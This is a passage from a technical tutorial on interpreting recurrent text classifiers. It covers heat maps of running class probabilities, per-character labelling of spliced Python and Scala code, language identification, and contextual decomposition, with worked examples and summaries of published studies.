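Here $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the classification head, not of the gates. In a one-directional LSTM, $h_t$ depends only on the first $t$ characters. One pass over "Slusarski" therefore gives the same nine predictions as classifying its nine prefixes ("S", "Sl", "Slu" and so on) separately.

If the head averages the hidden states, applying it to $h_t$ alone gives the wrong answer. Write $s_t = W h_t + b$ for the scores that come from one state. The logits for a prefix are the average of these scores, $z_t = (s_1 + \dots + s_t)/t$, so $t z_t = (t-1) z_{t-1} + s_t$. Rearranging this gives:

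$$
z_t - z_{t-1} = \frac{W h_t + b - z_{t-1}}{t}
$$

The program still needs only one pass if it keeps a running average, but dividing by $t$ means that later characters change the map less. Suppose the logit for phishing is 1 and the next state has a score of 5. The logit rises by 0.4 if this happens at the 10th character, but by 0.004 at the 1,000th. The map therefore makes early characters look more influential than late ones, even though their states have the same weight in the final average. A steady colour towards the end of a long email is partly a result of this division.

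A bidirectional network still needs a new backward pass for each prefix, because the backward states from a pass over the whole text contain information about characters after the prefix. A program can reuse the forward states, as Madureira and Schlangen (2020) note in *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*.

### A five-letter example

An invented classifier, small enough to compute by hand, shows how to read the colours. It decides whether a string contains more a's than b's, using one memory cell with all gates fixed at 1. Each "a" adds 0.462 to the cell and each "b" subtracts 0.462. The score for "more a's" is the hidden value $h_t = \tanh(c_t)$, and the other class has a fixed score of 0.216. The hidden value is 0 when the counts are equal and 0.432 when there is one extra "a", so a fixed score halfway between them makes the classifier right about every string.

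For the string "aaabb", the values are:

| Letter read | Cell | Hidden value | Probability of "more a's" | Change in hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | |
| a | 0.462 | 0.432 | 0.55 | +0.432 |
| a | 0.924 | 0.728 | 0.63 | +0.296 |
| a | 1.386 | 0.882 | 0.66 | +0.154 |
| b | 0.924 | 0.728 | 0.63 | −0.154 |
| b | 0.462 | 0.432 | 0.55 | −0.296 |

The first "a" and the last "b" have the same colour because the probability is 0.55 after each. But the "a" raised it from 0.45, and the "b" lowered it from 0.63. A reader who mistook this for an attribution map would conclude that every letter, including both b's, was evidence for more a's.

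The changes in the last column have the right signs and add up to the final score of 0.432. The sum always works out this way because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the last value minus the first.

The changes still divide the credit strangely. The three a's are interchangeable, but they get 0.432, 0.296 and 0.154 because $\tanh$ flattens as the cell's value grows. For "bbaaa", the final probability is again 0.55, but the a's get 0.296, 0.432 and 0.432. Each change correctly measures what a letter added to the letters before it, but not how much the classifier needed that letter to reach its final answer.

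### Finding known motifs in DNA

Lanchantin and colleagues studied classifiers that predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA. These proteins, called transcription factors, help control which genes are active. Many of them bind to a short, characteristic pattern of letters called a motif. Biologists have catalogued many motifs, so the researchers could compare their maps with known motifs.

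They used 108 datasets, one for each protein, and trained separate networks on each. Every string had 101 letters. A dataset had about 31,000 training strings on average and 1,000 test strings, half of which were binding sites.

Lanchantin and colleagues compared a bidirectional LSTM with a convolutional network, which slides short pattern detectors along the string, and with a hybrid, in which an LSTM processes the detectors' output. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random binding site above a random non-binding string. The best LSTM had a mean AUC of 0.876, the best convolutional network 0.902, and the best hybrid 0.925.

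In most of the tested strings, the running class probability switched from negative to positive near a known motif. For one binding site of the protein NFYB, the hybrid switched to the correct class, but the LSTM never did.

They also counted how often the maps picked out known motifs. From each binding site, they took the nine-letter stretch where the running prediction changed most strongly from negative to positive. For comparison, they took the nine-letter stretch with the highest total in a gradient map, which colours each letter by how strongly the final score responds to a small change in its input. A program checked whether each stretch resembled a catalogued motif for the protein that binds there. The table gives the average number of matches per 500 binding sites for the 57 proteins with a catalogued motif.

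| Network | Running class probability | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.5 | 138.6 |
| Hybrid | 113.2 | 168.1 |
| Convolutional | not tested | 243.9 |

For the LSTM, the running class probability led to a known motif in 11 percent of the binding sites, compared with 28 percent for the gradient map. The gradient map also did better for the hybrid, but by a smaller margin.

One likely reason is that a switch may come several letters after a motif, or in the second of two motifs that were both necessary. A motif that comes after the switch can't cause another switch. Choosing a single nine-letter stretch also discards the rest of the map, so the count tests only the largest jump.

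A faithful map can score badly on motif matching, because the network might rely on letters outside the motif. Lanchantin and colleagues found signs of this in the gradient maps. The hybrid was 99 percent confident about one binding site, and letters outside the motif influenced that prediction. The convolutional network matched the most motifs, although the hybrid was more accurate. Comparing the two maps of the same network avoids some of this difficulty, but the map that agrees better with the catalogue still scores higher.

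### Default classes and late switches in heartbeats

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, drew the same kind of map for measurements instead of letters, using recordings of single heartbeats. Their data contained 89,670 heartbeats from 47 patients, with each heartbeat recorded as a series of 216 measurements. An LSTM sorted them into normal beats and three other types, with an accuracy of 80.3 percent on patients it had not seen in training. A second LSTM read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time and classified 98.7 percent of them correctly. In both cases, training compared the true label only with the prediction at the last step.

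Both classifiers start by predicting a default class. The heartbeat classifier initially labels every recording "normal", by far the most common class. The digit classifier labels every image a nine for the first six pixels and then switches to seven. Those pixels come from the top edge of the image, which is normally blank, so the prediction changes before the network has read any part of a digit. The researchers could only guess why seven was the default. It is the second most common digit in the data, after one, and they suggest that its long flat top might make it easier to identify early.

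It is reasonable for a classifier to default to the most common class, which is the best guess when there is no evidence. But on a heat map, this default looks like evidence from the first character. A simple remedy is to show the prediction for an empty input next to the map, as in the first row of the "aaabb" table. If a phishing classifier starts at 0.9 and stays there, the opening words have not changed its prediction, even if the map colours them dark.

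In all the published heartbeat maps, the classifier also switches to the correct class surprisingly late, at the very end of the sequence. In the digit examples, it confidently identifies a five from halfway through the image but identifies a four correctly only at the end.

A late switch may mean either that the decisive evidence comes at the end or that the network stored it earlier in a form the head could not yet use. Training only on the last prediction does nothing to discourage the latter. Since all the recordings have the same length, the network could even learn when the end is coming.

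The researchers' other maps support the second explanation for at least some heartbeats. When they searched for the measurements that most reduced the class score when deleted, they often found the main spike of the heartbeat, or the small spike that a pacemaker produces just before it. Both spikes come before the final wave of a normal recording. The classifier apparently relied on them even though its running prediction hadn't yet changed.

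Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby conclude that the running class probability shows the tipping points of a decision but not which inputs were most important. They see one practical use for it, finding out how much of an input the classifier needs. If the prediction on most emails settled by the 400th character, one could consider cutting them off there. A late switch, as in the heartbeats, is a reason not to shorten the input.

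### What the head learned about unfinished inputs

A phishing probability of 0.8 after 20 characters of an email means, by definition, that the classifier would output 0.8 if those 20 characters were the whole email. It can also mean that 80 percent of emails that begin like this are phishing, but only if the probabilities for prefixes are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies.

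Even if a classifier trained only on complete emails is perfectly calibrated on them, its running class probability could be far too high or too low partway through an email. Training adjusts the head to work on final hidden states, and the states in the middle of an email may be quite different.

Averaging the predictions over a large test set is a simple way to detect some failures. Suppose half the emails in the set are phishing. If the classifier is calibrated on prefixes, its average probability of phishing should be about 0.5 after 10 characters and still about 0.5 after 100. The probabilities for individual emails move up and down, but the average shouldn't drift. If the average begins at 0.1 and rises to 0.5 only near the end, the early colours are not usable as forecasts. A constant average doesn't prove calibration, because errors on different emails can cancel.

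In related work, Madureira and Schlangen measured how often the predicted label changes as a sentence grows. They tested five kinds of network on ten English datasets, revealing one word at a time. Their measure, edit overhead, is the share of label assignments that were unnecessary. If a sentence gets a label at the first word and that label then changes three times, three of the four assignments were unnecessary, and the overhead is 0.75. Classifying whole sentences produced more switching than labelling each word, which makes sense because a sentence's class can depend on words the network hasn't read yet.

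They also retrained the networks on sentences cut off at random points. On nearly all the tasks, this reduced the switching and made the early predictions agree more often with the final ones. But it sometimes lowered the LSTM's accuracy on complete sentences. Accuracy fell from 82.17 to 72.83 percent on one sentiment dataset and from 94.51 to 93.85 percent on a dataset of pros and cons from product reviews. It rose slightly on one of the two datasets of user requests.

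Work on other kinds of network supports training on prefixes. *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation* (2026) studies translation systems that must decide whether to translate now or wait for more words. Training on prefixes reduced the calibration error of this decision by 31 to 46 percent, and by 48 to 55 percent when at most 30 percent of the sentence was visible. Further training on full sentences alone barely changed the error, so the improvement came from the prefixes and not just from more training.

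*ATCAT* (2025) takes a similar approach to classifying astronomical objects by how their brightness changes over time. With an extra training term that rewards correct early predictions, the model outperformed variants of an earlier classifier at every stage of observation. In one of the paper's tests, uncalibrated predictions with a stated probability of 94 percent were right only 60 percent of the time.

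However, retraining on prefixes produces a different classifier. The new classifier may be better for forecasting the class early, but even a well-calibrated map of it doesn't explain why an existing phishing filter blocked an email.

### Maps with a row for each class

A classifier with two classes needs only one number per character, because the two probabilities add up to one. If there are more classes, a single colour can show either the leading class or the probability of one chosen class, but not the probability of every class. *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf, 2021) solves this with a grid in which each row is a class, each column is a step in the text, and a stronger colour means a higher probability.

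They applied the tool to two LSTMs that read words. One classified film reviews as positive or negative with 85 percent accuracy, and the other sorted Reuters news articles into five topics with 93 percent accuracy. In one article about company earnings, no topic stands out until step 15, and the probabilities hardly change after step 20. In another, "earnings" and "acquisition" have similar probabilities throughout. A map showing only the most probable class would flip between two colours there, making small changes in probability look large. The same grid would suit a character-level classifier such as Robertson's, with one row for each of its 18 languages.

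The running class probability can also show behaviour that isn't visible in the final label. The film classifier correctly labelled one review negative, but its prediction jumped to strongly positive at the name of the actress Kristy Swanson. Garcia and colleagues regard this as an undesired bias, since nothing in the review up to that point was positive. The map is good evidence that the name moved the running prediction in this context. Showing a general bias would require putting the name into many reviews or replacing it with other names. Because the final label was correct, the jump doesn't show that the name caused an error.

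In one misclassified review, the prediction was mostly negative in the first half and became positive in the second. The later text praised a different film and ended with the words "academy award winner". The map suggests removing the passage about the other film to see whether the label changes.

Their tool also plots the distance between each hidden state and the next. *NVExplain* (2026) uses the same kind of quantity as a starting point for explaining time-series forecasts. These distances show where the network's internal state changed, but not whether the predicted class also changed.

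### Turning changes into contributions

Since changes in the score have a sign and add up to the total, several researchers have used them as attributions. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, did this for LSTMs that read words. For word $j$ and class $k$, their basic score is:

$$
\beta_{k,j} = \exp\big(W_k \cdot [\,o_T \odot (\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1}))\,]\big)
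$$

Here $W_k$ is the head's row of weights for class $k$, and $o_T$ is the output gate at the last word. The scores use this last gate at every step, which ties them to the final decision, so they can differ from the changes in the running score. The exponential turns the scores into factors that multiply together, where a factor of 1 means the letter had no effect. In the "aaabb" example, the five factors are 1.54, 1.34, 1.17, 0.86 and 0.74, and their product is 1.54, which is $e^{0.432}$.

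These scores don't account for what happens to the information later. Suppose the first word of a text sets a cell to 1, and at the second word the forget gate falls to 0.1 while nothing new enters, so the cell ends at 0.1. The changes in $\tanh(c)$ are +0.76 and −0.66. The map therefore shows strong evidence for the class followed by strong evidence against it, although the network only discarded most of the information from the first word.

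Murdoch and Szlam correct for this by multiplying each word's addition to the cell by all the later forget gates:

$$
e_{j,T} = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot g_j
$$

The additions $e_{1,T}$ to $e_{T,T}$ sum to the final cell state. The method then computes the changes in $\tanh$ as these additions accumulate. In the example, the first word now gets 0.10 and the second gets 0. The map is cleaner, but it gives the second word no credit for closing the gate. This would be a serious omission if the second word were "not" and made the network discard a positive opinion.

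To test the scores, the researchers searched for phrases with consistently high scores and built a simple rule-based classifier from them. It goes through a ranked list of these phrases and returns the class of the first one that appears in the text. The table shows the percentage of test items each classifier got right. The third dataset consists of questions about films.

| Classifier | Yelp reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | WikiMovies questions |
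|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from corrected scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from plain changes | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Both kinds of change did much better than gradients. The correction helped on Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, but not on the Treebank's single sentences, which fits the idea that forgetting matters more in long texts. Murdoch and Szlam found that the uncorrected changes varied widely from word to word, whereas the corrected scores were near 1 for most words.

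The test shows that the scores find phrases that predict the label. It is weaker evidence that they explain individual decisions, because an average over many texts can misdescribe a phrase's role in one of them. For example, the rules treat "gets the job done" as a sign of a positive review, but the LSTM correctly classified a negative review containing that phrase.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards, also uses changes in a running prediction. If the reward comes only at the end of a game, it is hard to know which actions earned it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) train an LSTM to predict the final reward after every step, then treat each change in the prediction as the reward for that step. If the prediction rises from 20 to 70 when the player picks up a key, that step gets a reward of 50.

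This works only if the intermediate predictions are meaningful, so the training has to include them. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives a compact version of the training objective, where $\hat G_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, $G$ is the actual final reward, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term:

$$
\big(\hat G_T - G\big)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(\hat G_t - G\big)^2
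$$

The first term of the loss depends only on the last prediction, as in the training of the heartbeat classifier, while the second penalises errors at every step. A text classifier could use the same design, with a classification loss for each prefix.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two other attribution methods but preferred changes in the prediction, partly because the others use information from later in the sequence. Excluding later information is sensible when rewarding an action, but it is less clearly an advantage when explaining a finished classification. If the last sentence of an email reveals that the alarming first paragraph was quoted from a security warning, the first paragraph's score should reflect that in a good explanation of the final answer.

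They also describe a problem they call explaining away. If a later state of the game shows the result of an earlier action, the LSTM can base its prediction on that state and ignore the action, which then gets no credit. They reduce the problem by giving the LSTM the differences between successive states. There is no equally simple remedy for text, where a phishing email may ask for a password in the first line and again in the last.

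Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, measure the change in the whole probability distribution. Their method, FIT, was built for data with several measurements at each time, such as a patient's heart rate and blood pressure. It starts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the predictions after and before a time step. It then subtracts the part of the change that the chosen measurement doesn't explain. A character-level classifier receives only one character at each step, so there is nothing to subtract, and the score is:

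$$
I_t = \sum_k p_t(k)\,\ln\frac{p_t(k)}{p_{t-1}(k)}
$$

For "aaabb", the first "a" scores 0.023, while the second "a" and the last "b" both score about 0.01. The divergence is never negative, so the score doesn't show whether a letter supported or opposed the class.

In two artificial tests where the relevant measurement changes over time, FIT found the important moments much better than the alternatives. However, the tests defined important moments as those when the underlying state changed, which a method based on changes should find. Hospital records have no known right answer, so Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the measurements that each method rated highest and checked how much the predictions worsened. FIT did best at explaining predictions of death, but not at explaining predictions of treatment.

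Such tests can also mislead when a map doesn't show whether evidence counts for or against a class. *TIMING* (2025) points out that removing both kinds of evidence together can leave the prediction almost unchanged. If one passage raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, a map that correctly marks both looks useless when both are removed at once. The paper proposes removing evidence step by step and adding up the size of each change in the prediction, so that opposite effects don't cancel.

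*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a map with one score per step cannot represent how an earlier input alters the effect of a later one. In "not good", for example, the change at "good" may be negative. The map correctly records that change but doesn't show that "good" would have had the opposite effect without "not".

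### Masks that a network learns

One can also test which parts of the complete input the final answer depends on, instead of following the prediction through the text. In the "aaabb" example, deleting any one "a" lowers the final score from 0.432 to 0, so all three a's are equally important. However, the effects no longer add up to the final score. Deleting either "b" raises the score by 0.296, so the five effects sum to 0.704 instead of 0.432.

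Deleting one input at a time can miss evidence that is repeated, and trying every combination is impossible. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby therefore adapted a method from image recognition that searches for a good combination. It gives each measurement $x_t$ a mask value $m_t$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the measurement and 0 replaces it with a constant $r$. The search minimises:

$$
s_c\big(m \odot x + r(1-m)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_t (1-m_t) + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_{t+1}-m_t|
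$$

The first term is the score of the correct class, so minimising it produces a mask that deletes the evidence for that class. The second term penalises deleting too much. The third favours continuous stretches over scattered points, which makes the mask less likely to depend on the network's odd reactions to unnatural inputs. The search begins with nothing deleted and makes 500 small adjustments for each recording.

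These masks reduced the class score more efficiently than simpler deletions or gradients did, partly because the search optimises for that reduction. The researchers also consulted a cardiologist, and the masks largely agreed with medical theory. For example, they highlighted the wide downward wave that often accompanies one kind of conduction fault. This agreement makes the masks plausible, while the drop in the score is the evidence for their faithfulness. The choice of $r$ still matters. For white digits on a black background, replacing pixels with black gave clear results, but replacing them with the average pixel value worked less well.

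Text has no obvious equivalent of a black pixel, and a letter can't be partly masked. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) therefore apply the mask to the embedding vectors. Multiplying a vector by 0.25 shortens it without changing its direction. They also train a second network, a bidirectional LSTM, to produce the masks, which avoids a separate search for each input. Training took almost 16 hours, and the network then produced masks for 103,638 DNA strings in 20 minutes.

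The training aims for a smooth mask that exposes neither too much nor too little. The classifier should still recognise the correct class from the masked string, but be as uncertain as possible when it is given only what the mask hides. The classifier in the experiment was a transformer that identifies the organism a piece of DNA comes from, at three levels of detail. It reads 1,500 letters in groups of six. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over the classes.

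| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete string | 99.05 | 97.39 | 71.67 |
| Masked string | 98.39 | 95.51 | 69.88 |
| Masked, with mask values rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42 | 52.6 | 40.86 |
| Inverted mask | 46.70 | 28.21 | 5.71 |

Masking the strings preserves nearly all the accuracy, while inverting the masks removes much of it. But the comparison is uneven because the average mask value is 0.73, so the inverted masks let through far less of the string. Random masks of the same two sizes would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of letters.

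Rounding the masks corresponds to drawing a picture that highlights some letters and leaves out the rest. With rounded masks, shown in the third row of the table, accuracy at the phylum level falls to 52.6 percent. The faintly coloured letters that such a picture omits therefore contained information the classifier needed.

Berman and colleagues also had a version of the default-class problem. Their method assumes that a classifier gives all classes equal probability when the string is completely masked, but this classifier averages over all positions and still gave some classes higher probability on a blank input. They had to apply the mask a second time, just before the averaging. They designed the method for text as well as DNA, but tested it only on DNA.

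## A label for every character in mixed Python and Scala code

Training corrected only the heartbeat classifier's last prediction, so its earlier predictions are hard to interpret. A network can instead learn from a correct label at every character. Its heat map then shows its prediction for each character.

### Two libraries spliced together

In 2017 a programmer tried this in an informal experiment on source code from scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, and scalaz, a Scala library. A script alternately took a few dozen characters from a Python file and a few dozen from a Scala file. It ignored word boundaries, so in one passage "probabilistic" breaks off after "probabi", several lines of Scala follow, and the Python text resumes with "listic".

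The script varied the order of the files and the lengths of the pieces at random, so the LSTM never saw the same sequence twice. It read the spliced text from left to right and learned to label each character as Python or Scala. After the LSTM had trained for a few hours on 80 percent of the files, the programmer printed spliced passages from the other 20 percent. The background color showed the LSTM's prediction, from white for Python to dark red for Scala, and the font size showed the true label, small for Python and large for Scala. Mistakes appeared as small letters on red or large letters on white.

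The programmer judged these maps by eye and gave no accuracy figure. The test files came from the same two libraries as the training files, so the network could have learned a shortcut, such as relying on the word "scalaz" or the layout of scikit-learn's comments. Only a test on other projects would reveal this.

Numerical checks for such maps exist. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a competition to find false statements in the output of language models, which scored predictions character by character. One measure compares the set $P$ of characters that a system marks with the set $G$ that human annotators marked:

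$$
\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}
$$

The other measure is the correlation between the system's probability for each character and the probability derived from the annotators' marks. If a Python piece has 40 characters and the network marks only the last 38, the overlap score is 38/40, or 0.95. The score can therefore be high even if the network is late at every switch of language. This delay is easy to see in coloured text.

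### What the extra labels change

A classifier with one label $y$ per text usually learns by minimising $-\log p_T(y)$, where $p_T$ is its prediction after the last character. With a label $y_t$ for every character, the loss becomes:

$$
-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)
$$

Every prediction now has its own term in the loss. Suppose a text has 300 characters of Scala followed by 30 of Python. A classifier trained to predict the main language of a text should still predict Scala at the end, but a network trained with a label for every character should have switched to Python.

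Graves and Schmidhuber explain in *Framewise Phoneme Classification with Bidirectional LSTM and Other Neural Network Architectures* that each output estimates the probability of a class at one position in the input. That probability is conditional on the input so far if the network reads in one direction, or on the whole input if it reads in both.

The estimate also depends on the training text. The spliced code changed language every few dozen characters, so the network could learn to predict frequent switches. In an ordinary Scala file, which never switches, it might too often label English comments as Python.

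Even a well-trained label does not measure the character's influence. A blank space in the middle of a Scala passage should be dark red, although the network would probably give the same labels if the space were missing. To measure the influence of character $s$ on the label at position $t$, one could replace that character and compare the predictions:

$$
D_{s,t} = p_t(\text{Scala} \mid x) - p_t(\text{Scala} \mid x \text{ with character } s \text{ replaced})
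$$

A passage of 200 characters has 40,000 of these effects, and the map shows only 200 predictions.

### Colour that lags behind the evidence

The programmer singled out two mistakes by the left-to-right network. One passage opened with "package scalaz", which is plainly Scala, but the prediction became confident only at about the "g" of "package". Elsewhere, some Scala code came right before the three quotation marks that open a block of documentation in Python, and the network labelled only the third mark as Python.

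The network made both mistakes because it had to label each character before reading the next one, and a "p" or a single quotation mark is common in both languages.

An invented calculation shows how the probability could build up. Suppose that, after a long stretch of Scala, there is a 2 percent chance that the text has just switched to Python. Suppose also that a quotation mark is 5 times as likely at this point if the text is now Python, that a second mark straight after it is 10 times as likely, and that a third is 45 times as likely. Multiplying the odds by these factors gives:

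| Characters read | Probability of Python |
|---|---|
| No quotation marks | 2% |
| One mark | 9% |
| Two marks | 51% |
| Three marks | 98% |

The label for the first mark is wrong, but 9 percent is the correct probability given the characters processed so far. As with the "k" in "Slusarski", the colour changes only once there is enough evidence, which here is two characters after the language changes.

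One remedy is to delay each label until the network has processed a little more of the input. Graves and Schmidhuber tested this in the mid-2000s on recorded speech, which they cut into frames 10 milliseconds apart. With a five-frame delay, the network labels each frame only after processing five more. The table gives the percentage of test frames that each LSTM labelled correctly.

| Direction of reading | Correct frames |
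|---|---|
| Forwards, no delay | 64.6% |
| Backwards, no delay | 64.7% |
| Forwards, five-frame delay | 66.0% |
| Both directions | 69.8% |

The networks had roughly the same number of weights, so size does not explain the differences. In the code experiment, a two-character delay would have let the network read all three quotation marks before labelling the first.

Graves and Schmidhuber also plotted the two halves of a bidirectional network separately for the phrase "one oh five". The forward half tended to find the ends of sounds, and the backward half tended to find their starts. A lag would produce this pattern, because each half responds late to the edge it reaches first.

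### Later text that colours earlier letters

When the programmer made the LSTM bidirectional, the lag mostly disappeared, and "package scalaz" was red from the first "p". This happened because the backward half had already processed the rest of the phrase when it reached that "p", which on its own was no better evidence than before.

In a bidirectional map, editing a word can recolour the letters before it. Such a map is better than a left-to-right one at showing where each language begins and ends, but worse at showing which characters the labels are based on.

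### A fault that looks like a rule

The bidirectional network also made a new kind of mistake. In the phrase "Comparison of Calibration", from a Python file, it labelled the middle of "Calibration" as Scala.

The programmer traced this to how the software handled long texts. It cut them into chunks of 128 characters and, because of a setting called "stateful", started each chunk with the memory left from the previous one. This is correct for a forward LSTM, which finishes the first chunk at character 128 and continues at 129. The backward LSTM reads the second chunk from character 256 down to 129, so it should begin with a memory of the text after 256. Instead, it began with the memory it had after finishing the first chunk, at character 1. Its predictions just before character 256 therefore drew on text from about 250 characters earlier.

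Someone who saw only the coloured word might invent a reason for it, perhaps that "libra" resembles a name in the Scala library. The programmer's clue was that the mistakes came at regular intervals, which no rule of either language would explain. Starting every chunk 50 characters later would be a direct test. If the network had learned something about "Calibration", the red patch should stay on the same letters, but if the carried-over memory caused the mistakes, the patch should move with the chunks.

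The programmer switched off the carried-over memory, lengthened the chunks to 200 characters, used four layers and trained the network for a day. The odd patches disappeared and the boundaries became sharp. Because the programmer made all these changes at once, the maps do not show how much each one helped. A drawback of the new arrangement is that characters near the edge of a chunk have context on only one side. Graves and Schmidhuber had an easier case because their recordings were separate sentences, and they reset the network's activations to zero after each one.

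### Labelling the language of each letter

Kocmi and Bojar (2017), in *LanideNN*, used the same approach to find where a text changes from one human language to another. Their network labels each character as one of 131 languages or as HTML. It is bidirectional, with 500 gated recurrent units in each direction. These units are simpler than LSTM units and did slightly better in their trials. The network reads text in non-overlapping windows of 200 characters.

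The training text consisted of shuffled lines from all the languages, joined without line breaks. Otherwise, the network could have learned that languages change at line breaks, a shortcut that would fail on most mixed text. Most language switches fell between sentences, so the training text had few examples of a foreign word inside a sentence.

LanideNN identified the language of 95.0 percent of 13,100 short texts, which averaged 142 characters. On the languages that two popular tools also covered, it scored 95.5 percent, compared with 91.2 for Langid.py and 89.1 for Google's CLD2. Kocmi and Bojar note that their network may have benefited from training on other texts from the same sources as the test texts.

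These figures measure accuracy per text, not per character. A text counts as correct if the most common label among its characters is right, so a text with 80 correct characters out of 142 scores the same as one with all 142 correct. Kocmi and Bojar also plotted the probabilities along a few mixed texts of 50 to 130 characters and marked the true boundaries, but they did not measure how accurately the network found them. For these plots, they limited the network to the two languages present, but it still labeled some Italian and German as English.

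Some of the mistakes depend on how finely the labels divide the languages. The most common confusion, with 64 cases, was between "ind" (Indonesian) and "msa", the international standard code for Malay, which is very similar to Indonesian. Kocmi and Bojar took "msa" to mean Modern Standard Arabic and blamed noisy training data. The second most common, with 36 cases, was between "Estonian" and "Standard Estonian".

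Apple's *Language Identification from Very Short Strings* describes a two-layer bidirectional LSTM that labels each character and then takes a majority vote. It made 15 to 60 percent fewer errors than Apple's previous method, depending on the language, and helps choose the right corrections on phone keyboards. Toftrup, Sørensen and colleagues (2021) confirmed its performance in *A reproduction of Apple’s bi-directional LSTM models for language identification* and attributed its mistakes to confusion between related languages.

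### Bytes and mixed sentences in 2026

A classifier that reads small units of text does not necessarily label each one. CommonLingua, released in April 2026 by the mobile industry association GSMA and the company Pleias, identifies 334 languages directly from bytes (GSMA, 2026). Its code, *ByteHybrid*, averages the vectors from all positions and produces a single label for the text. One could apply its classification head to each byte and colour the results, but those outputs were never compared with correct labels during training. The head also contains a nonlinear step, so the byte scores would not generally average to the text's score.

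Mariappan (2026), in *programming-language-identification-100plus-lite*, trained the same design to recognise 107 programming languages. In a comparison covering 26 of those languages, the model correctly identified 90.9 percent of test snippets. But it too gives one label per snippet, so it would not show where Python ends and Scala begins.

In *MixLID* (October 2026), Hong, Jang and colleagues trained a transformer to label the language of each subword, rather than each byte. They used about 123 million examples, each in a single language, and gave nearly every word the language label of its sentence. The model identified the language of 99.7 percent of the sentences in one standard test, but it labelled only 53.8 percent of the subwords correctly in sentences that mix two languages.

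Hong and colleagues then continued training on about 634,000 further examples. Some were real mixed-language sentences, and others were texts in which they had replaced words with related words from another language. Accuracy on the mixed sentences rose to 93.2 percent, ranging from 83.3 percent for Danish and English to 98.0 percent for German and English.

A correct label at every position is therefore not enough if all the positions in a training text have the same label. A network can do well on such texts by labelling every word with the language of the whole sentence, and it will then give a foreign word the same colour as its neighbours. The spliced code prevented this in the Python and Scala experiment because the correct label changed every few dozen characters.

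## Dividing the class score among the letters of a word

When a classifier gives a whole word or text one label, the individual characters have no labels to colour, but an attribution map can still score them. Contextual decomposition does this for LSTMs by splitting the network's memory into a part that comes from chosen characters and a part that comes from everything else. Murdoch, Liu and Yu developed it in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) for networks that read words. Murdoch and Szlam's earlier method gave each word a single score, whereas contextual decomposition can also score a group of words or letters as a unit.

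### Splitting the memory in two

Suppose the chosen characters are the "ski" in "Slusarski". After each letter, the method writes the cell state and the hidden state as sums:

$$
c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t
$$

The $\beta$ parts hold what comes from "ski" alone. The $\gamma$ parts hold everything else, including anything that "ski" produces only in combination with "Slusar". All the parts start at zero, and the method updates them at every letter.

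Multiplying by a weight matrix preserves the split, because $Uh = U\beta + U\gamma$. The functions $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ do not preserve it. For example, $\tanh(1+1)$ is 0.96, but $\tanh(1)+\tanh(1)$ is 1.52. The method therefore adds the terms inside the function one at a time, records how much each term changes the result, and averages over the possible orders. With two terms, the share of $y_1$ is:

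$$
L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]
$$

The shares of $y_1$ and $y_2$ add up to $\tanh(y_1+y_2)$. This averaging corresponds to the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players.

The "aaabb" classifier, whose final hidden value is 0.432, shows the effect. Its gates are fixed at 1, so only the last $\tanh$ needs splitting:

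| Chosen letters | Their part of the cell | The rest's part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "a" | 0.462 | 0 | 0.432 |
| One "b" | −0.462 | 0.924 | −0.364 |
| All three a's | 1.386 | −0.924 | 1.021 |
| Both b's | −0.924 | 1.386 | −0.589 |

All three a's get the same score, unlike in the map of changes in the running score. The scores of "aaa" and "bb" add up to the final class score, 0.432, as they should. But the five single-letter scores add up to 0.568, because each comes from a different split of the word. A map that colours each letter by its single score therefore doesn't show how the class score divides among the letters.

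### Products of gates

In a real LSTM, the gates vary, and the cell update multiplies them by other quantities: $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. After the averaging step, each gate is a sum of a part from the chosen letters, a part from the other letters, and a part from the constant $b$. Multiplying out the update gives 15 products. Murdoch and colleagues credit five of them to the chosen letters:

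| Part of the gate | Old memory, chosen | Old memory, rest | New content, chosen | New content, rest | New content, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen letters | **chosen** | rest | **chosen** | rest | **chosen** |
| Other letters | rest | rest | rest | rest | rest |
| Constant | **chosen** | rest | **chosen** | rest | rest |

The hidden state still needs the output gate. Murdoch and colleagues split $\tanh(c_t)$ but leave the gate whole, so $\beta_t = o_t \odot L(\beta^c_t)$. After the last letter, the classification head gives the logit for class $k$:

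$$
z_k = v_k \cdot \beta_T + v_k \cdot \gamma_T + d_k
$$

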